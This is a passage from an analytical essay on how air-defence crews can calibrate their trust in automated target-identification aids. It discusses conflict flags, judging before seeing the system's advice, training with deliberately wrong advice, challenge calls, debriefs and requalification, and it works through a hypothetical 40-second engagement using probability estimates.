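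*Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, a preliminary study of tools for choosing where to divert an aircraft, reports that pilots refused to work out during an emergency how far to trust the system. They also seemed to prefer unobtrusive hints about relevant data to a ranked list of options. The pilots' refusal is a reason for air-defence crews to discuss their system's reliability at the start of a watch, before they have to use the system.

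A warning about a failed sensor is more specific. In the invented example based on the Gettysburg shootdown, knowing that the IFF was faulty made holding fire a better choice than firing. A display could put "IFF unreliable" beside the missing reply, or the software could stop counting the missing reply as evidence. Reading the warning takes a second. Detecting faults that come and go, as the Gettysburg's did, is harder.

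*Impact of civilians on the effectiveness of blue force tracking* (Bryant, 2013) tested a related problem with 24 people in an infantry simulation. A display of friendly positions greatly improved how well they identified targets when it was up to date. When the positions were 10 seconds old, people were significantly more likely to shoot friendly soldiers. Bryant told them about the delay in one of the two delayed conditions, but the study's summary does not mention any benefit from the warning.

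When a display warns only that a friendly unit's position data is late, the crew must still estimate where the unit is now. In 10 seconds, a soldier running at 3 metres per second moves 30 metres, while a jet flying at 250 metres per second moves 2.5 km. Drawing a circle around the last reported position, with the distance travelled as its radius, would spare the crew the calculation.

### Flagging a conflict and judging first

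A conflict flag appears when the crew's intended action does not fit the system's data. On the Vincennes, the flag might have shown "target climbing" as the crew prepared to fire. The system can produce the flag without monitoring the crew's conversation, because selecting a target for engagement is enough to show what they believe.

If the flag appeared at every disagreement, crews would soon ignore it. In the earlier example of 5,000 tracks, of which 100 are hostile, the officer and the system would disagree almost 590 times. About 480 of these would be friendly tracks that the officer wrongly suspected and the system did not classify as hostile. Showing the flag only when someone begins the firing sequence would make it much rarer.

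The flag would take a second or two to read. Making an officer press a button to dismiss it would draw more attention to it, but could be dangerous in a real attack. An extra step can easily go wrong, as when the officer on the Vincennes kept pressing the wrong button. None of the TADMUS or pilot experiments described above tested this kind of flag.

Another option is to record the officer's judgement of a track before showing the system's label, so that the officer has something to compare with it. In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, volunteers under time pressure who answered before seeing the system's advice followed bad advice less often and scored about as well overall.

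On a ship, one operator could work with the automatic labels hidden and enter a judgement about each suspicious track. If this takes three seconds, it uses 6% of a 50-second decision but almost a quarter of a 13-second one, so it is most useful for aircraft the crew can watch for several minutes. A record of these judgements would also let commanders measure how often people change their minds and whether they are right to.

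However, hurried people who judge first may also cling to their answer when the advice against it is correct. The West Point cadets answered first and rarely followed wrong advice, but because all of them answered first, their results do not show how much answering first helped.

### Practising with wrong advice

A crew that trains only with working equipment learns that checking is a waste of time. Instructors can correct this by planting faults, such as labelling a returning jet as a missile, freezing old IFF replies on the screen or delaying the shared track picture. Patriot trainees already rehearse incidents like those of 2003. Faulty aids can be used even with live ammunition. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports a live-fire experiment in which military police used an aid that was only 60% reliable in some scenarios. The experiment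 measured their performance but did not try to train them.

Choosing how often the system should fail in training is difficult. If it is wrong half the time, trainees may learn to distrust a system they should follow. If it is wrong on one track in 100, a trainee who sees 20 tracks has only an 18% chance of seeing a mistake. Instructors could include many faults but link them to conditions that crews can recognise, such as a jet descending towards its base or clutter near a coastline. Trainees would then learn both that the system can fail and when to doubt it.

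### Challenges and stop calls

Crew members also need to practise giving evidence when they raise a doubt, which the officer on the Vincennes who said "possible COMAIR" did not do. They could rehearse stating the track number, the contradictory fact (such as "climbing through nine thousand") and the check required.

The person in charge should have to answer the challenge, even if only with "heard, firing". Otherwise, they can dismiss it with a raised hand. The TADMUS results are slightly encouraging because officers using its display tended to refer to tracks more precisely and to ask for clarification when an order was ambiguous. However, the increase in requests for clarification was too small to be statistically reliable.

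Crews need to practice cease-fire calls separately, including calls made after launch. In a simulator, a junior operator might suddenly see a friendly symbol and have to call "hold fire", which takes about two seconds, without waiting for the battle watch captain. Some of the friendly symbols should mark hostile targets, so that instructors can measure how many valid shots crews stop by mistake. TADMUS teamwork training covered communication and mutual support, but its results do not isolate the effect of rehearsing a challenge or stopping a shot. The Navy's initiatives since the Gettysburg shootdown are too recent to show whether such practice works.

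### Debriefs and requalification

Debriefs take no time during an engagement, and some of the better evidence on military teams supports them. *Guided team self-correction* (2008) compared two methods with US Navy command and control teams. The usual debrief went through events in order, and the team participated less. In guided self-correction, teams examined their own work using a model of good teamwork. Compared with the usual debrief, self-correction gave teams a more accurate understanding of teamwork in a study of 25 teams, and led to better teamwork and better outcomes in a study of 13.

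The debrief should use recorded data, since several Vincennes operators shared the same false memory of the airliner's altitude. In the final TADMUS experiment, teams could replay events on the new display. The debrief should also cover occasions when people rejected good advice and nothing bad happened, because the crew would otherwise learn from them that rejecting it was safe. The U.S. Navy's *Team and Unit Self-Assessment Playbook* (2024) sets out a four-step cycle for teams (align, assess, analyze and address) that could include such reviews.

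A software update can make a crew's experience misleading. In the running example, the system wrongly flags 2% of friendly tracks. If 1 track in 50 is hostile, a disputed track has a 14% chance of being hostile, and the crew should hold fire. If an update reduces the false flags to 0.5%, that chance rises to 39%, and the crew should fire. Officers who still held fire out of habit would be rejecting advice they should now follow, although they were right to reject it before the update.

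Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to readjust their reliance when a system's performance changes or conflicts with other sources. Requalification would give crews a chance to do so before the next watch. Twenty ordinary tracks might not reveal any difference between the versions, so instructors should choose cases that the old and new software treat differently. An hour of practice and a short test may be enough for a minor update, while a new model might require much more. None of the experiments above tested requalification, so these times are guesses.

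### Reducing one error can increase the other

A measure that reduces automation bias can increase algorithm aversion. In an earlier invented example, crews received 1,000 recommendations to fire, rejected 38 of the 950 correct ones and followed 25 of the 50 wrong ones. Suppose practice with faulty advice halves the share of wrong recommendations that crews follow, but raises the share of correct ones they reject from 4% to 6%. Crews would then make about 12 fewer wrong shots and reject 19 more correct recommendations.

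The training increased the total number of errors but may still have reduced the harm. If a missed threat is five times as bad as a wrong shot, the training is worthwhile as long as no more than two of the 19 additional threats get through. That risk might be acceptable for a ship with several other defences but not for an isolated battery. Tests of such training therefore need to include both good and bad advice.

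The middle columns below are judgements about the likely effects, based on how each measure works. The last column lists who took part in the most relevant experiments.

| Measure | Following wrong advice | Rejecting good advice | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for and against | Less | Less | Navy officers, as part of a larger display |
| Reliability in present conditions | Less | Less | Instructor pilots in an icing simulator |
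| Warning of a sensor fault | Less | More, if the warning is false | 24 people in an infantry simulation, with delayed data |
| Conflict flag | Less, if it includes contrary data | Less | None in these studies |
| Judging first | Less | Possibly more | Civilian volunteers |
| Critical-thinking training | Less | Less, if it covers both explanations | Navy, Army and other officers |
| Practice with wrong advice | Less | Possibly more | None in these studies |
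| Rehearsed challenges and stop calls | Less | Possibly more | Navy officers, only within general teamwork training |
| Guided debriefs | Less | Less, if they cover both errors | Navy teams |
| Requalification after updates | Less | Less | None in these studies |

The military studies mostly measured teamwork, reasoning or timely defence, not how often crews correctly overruled a machine, and they used older kinds of software. *Trusted Partners*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that trust in AI has been studied much less than trust in traditional automation, and that defence research has focused more on building trustworthy features into systems than on studying trust within human-machine teams.

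### A 40-second illustration

This hypothetical example does not describe an official procedure. A ship's system labels a low, fast track as a sea-skimming missile, and the crew has 40 seconds left to order a shot. The identification officer doubts the label because two friendly jets are due back from that direction, one of them with broken IFF. The ship is in approval mode, so preparing an interceptor cannot launch it.

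| Time | Who acts | What they say or do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 s | Air-defence officer | Announces the track number, the system's label and the 40-second deadline; a weapons operator prepares an interceptor |
| 4–8 s | Identification officer | Challenges the label and mentions the two jets and the broken IFF |
| 8–10 s | Captain | Orders the checks and says that the decision will come at 30 seconds |
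| 10–30 s | Three operators, working at the same time | One calls the aircraft by radio, one asks the aircraft controller to locate both jets, and one examines the track's history |
| 30 s | Air-defence officer | Calls time and reports what the checks found |
| 30–35 s | Captain | Orders the crew to fire or hold |
| 35–40 s | Weapons operator | Carries out the order, with a few seconds to correct a mistake |

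The crew stops checking at 30 seconds, even if a reply seems imminent. The captain can stop earlier if an answer settles the matter. *Critical Thinking in Tactical Decision Making* proposes a similar "quick test", which weighs the cost of delay, the cost of a mistake and how unusual the situation is. It found that experienced officers often gained time by estimating when this particular enemy was likely to fire, while less experienced ones relied on the weapon's nominal range. The captain in the example would need to make that estimate before the countdown started.

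The controller's answer is probably the most useful of the three. Suppose that when the track is a friendly jet, the controller correctly locates it there 80% of the time, mistakenly places both jets elsewhere 10% of the time and does not answer the other 10%. When the track is a missile, those figures are 2%, 88% and 10%. If the other checks are inconclusive, and the system and the identification officer are as accurate as in the earlier examples, the results are:

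| Controller's answer | Missile campaign: 1 track in 10 is hostile | Quiet patrol: 1 track in 50 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly jet is there | 2% chance of hostility: hold | Under 1%: hold |
| Both jets are elsewhere | 89%: fire | 59%: fire |
| No answer | 47%: fire | 14%: hold |

The default matters only in the last row, when the crew has learned nothing new. The captain should have announced at the start of the watch whether the campaign or patrol default applied. The rules of engagement must also permit the shot.

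The controller has to answer from radar or radio contact with the jets, because reading back the flight schedule that prompted the officer's doubt would add no independent evidence.

If proof that the track is friendly arrives after launch, whoever receives it should call "hold fire" immediately, because the interceptor in the earlier time budget takes only about six seconds to reach a target 5 km away. If the captain holds fire and the track turns out to be a missile, the ship may still have short-range guns and decoys, but it will have lost its chance to intercept at the preferred distance.

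A crew could practise this about 20 times in an hour, with a two-minute debrief after each run. The system should be right in most of the runs, and the instructor should not tell the crew which ones.
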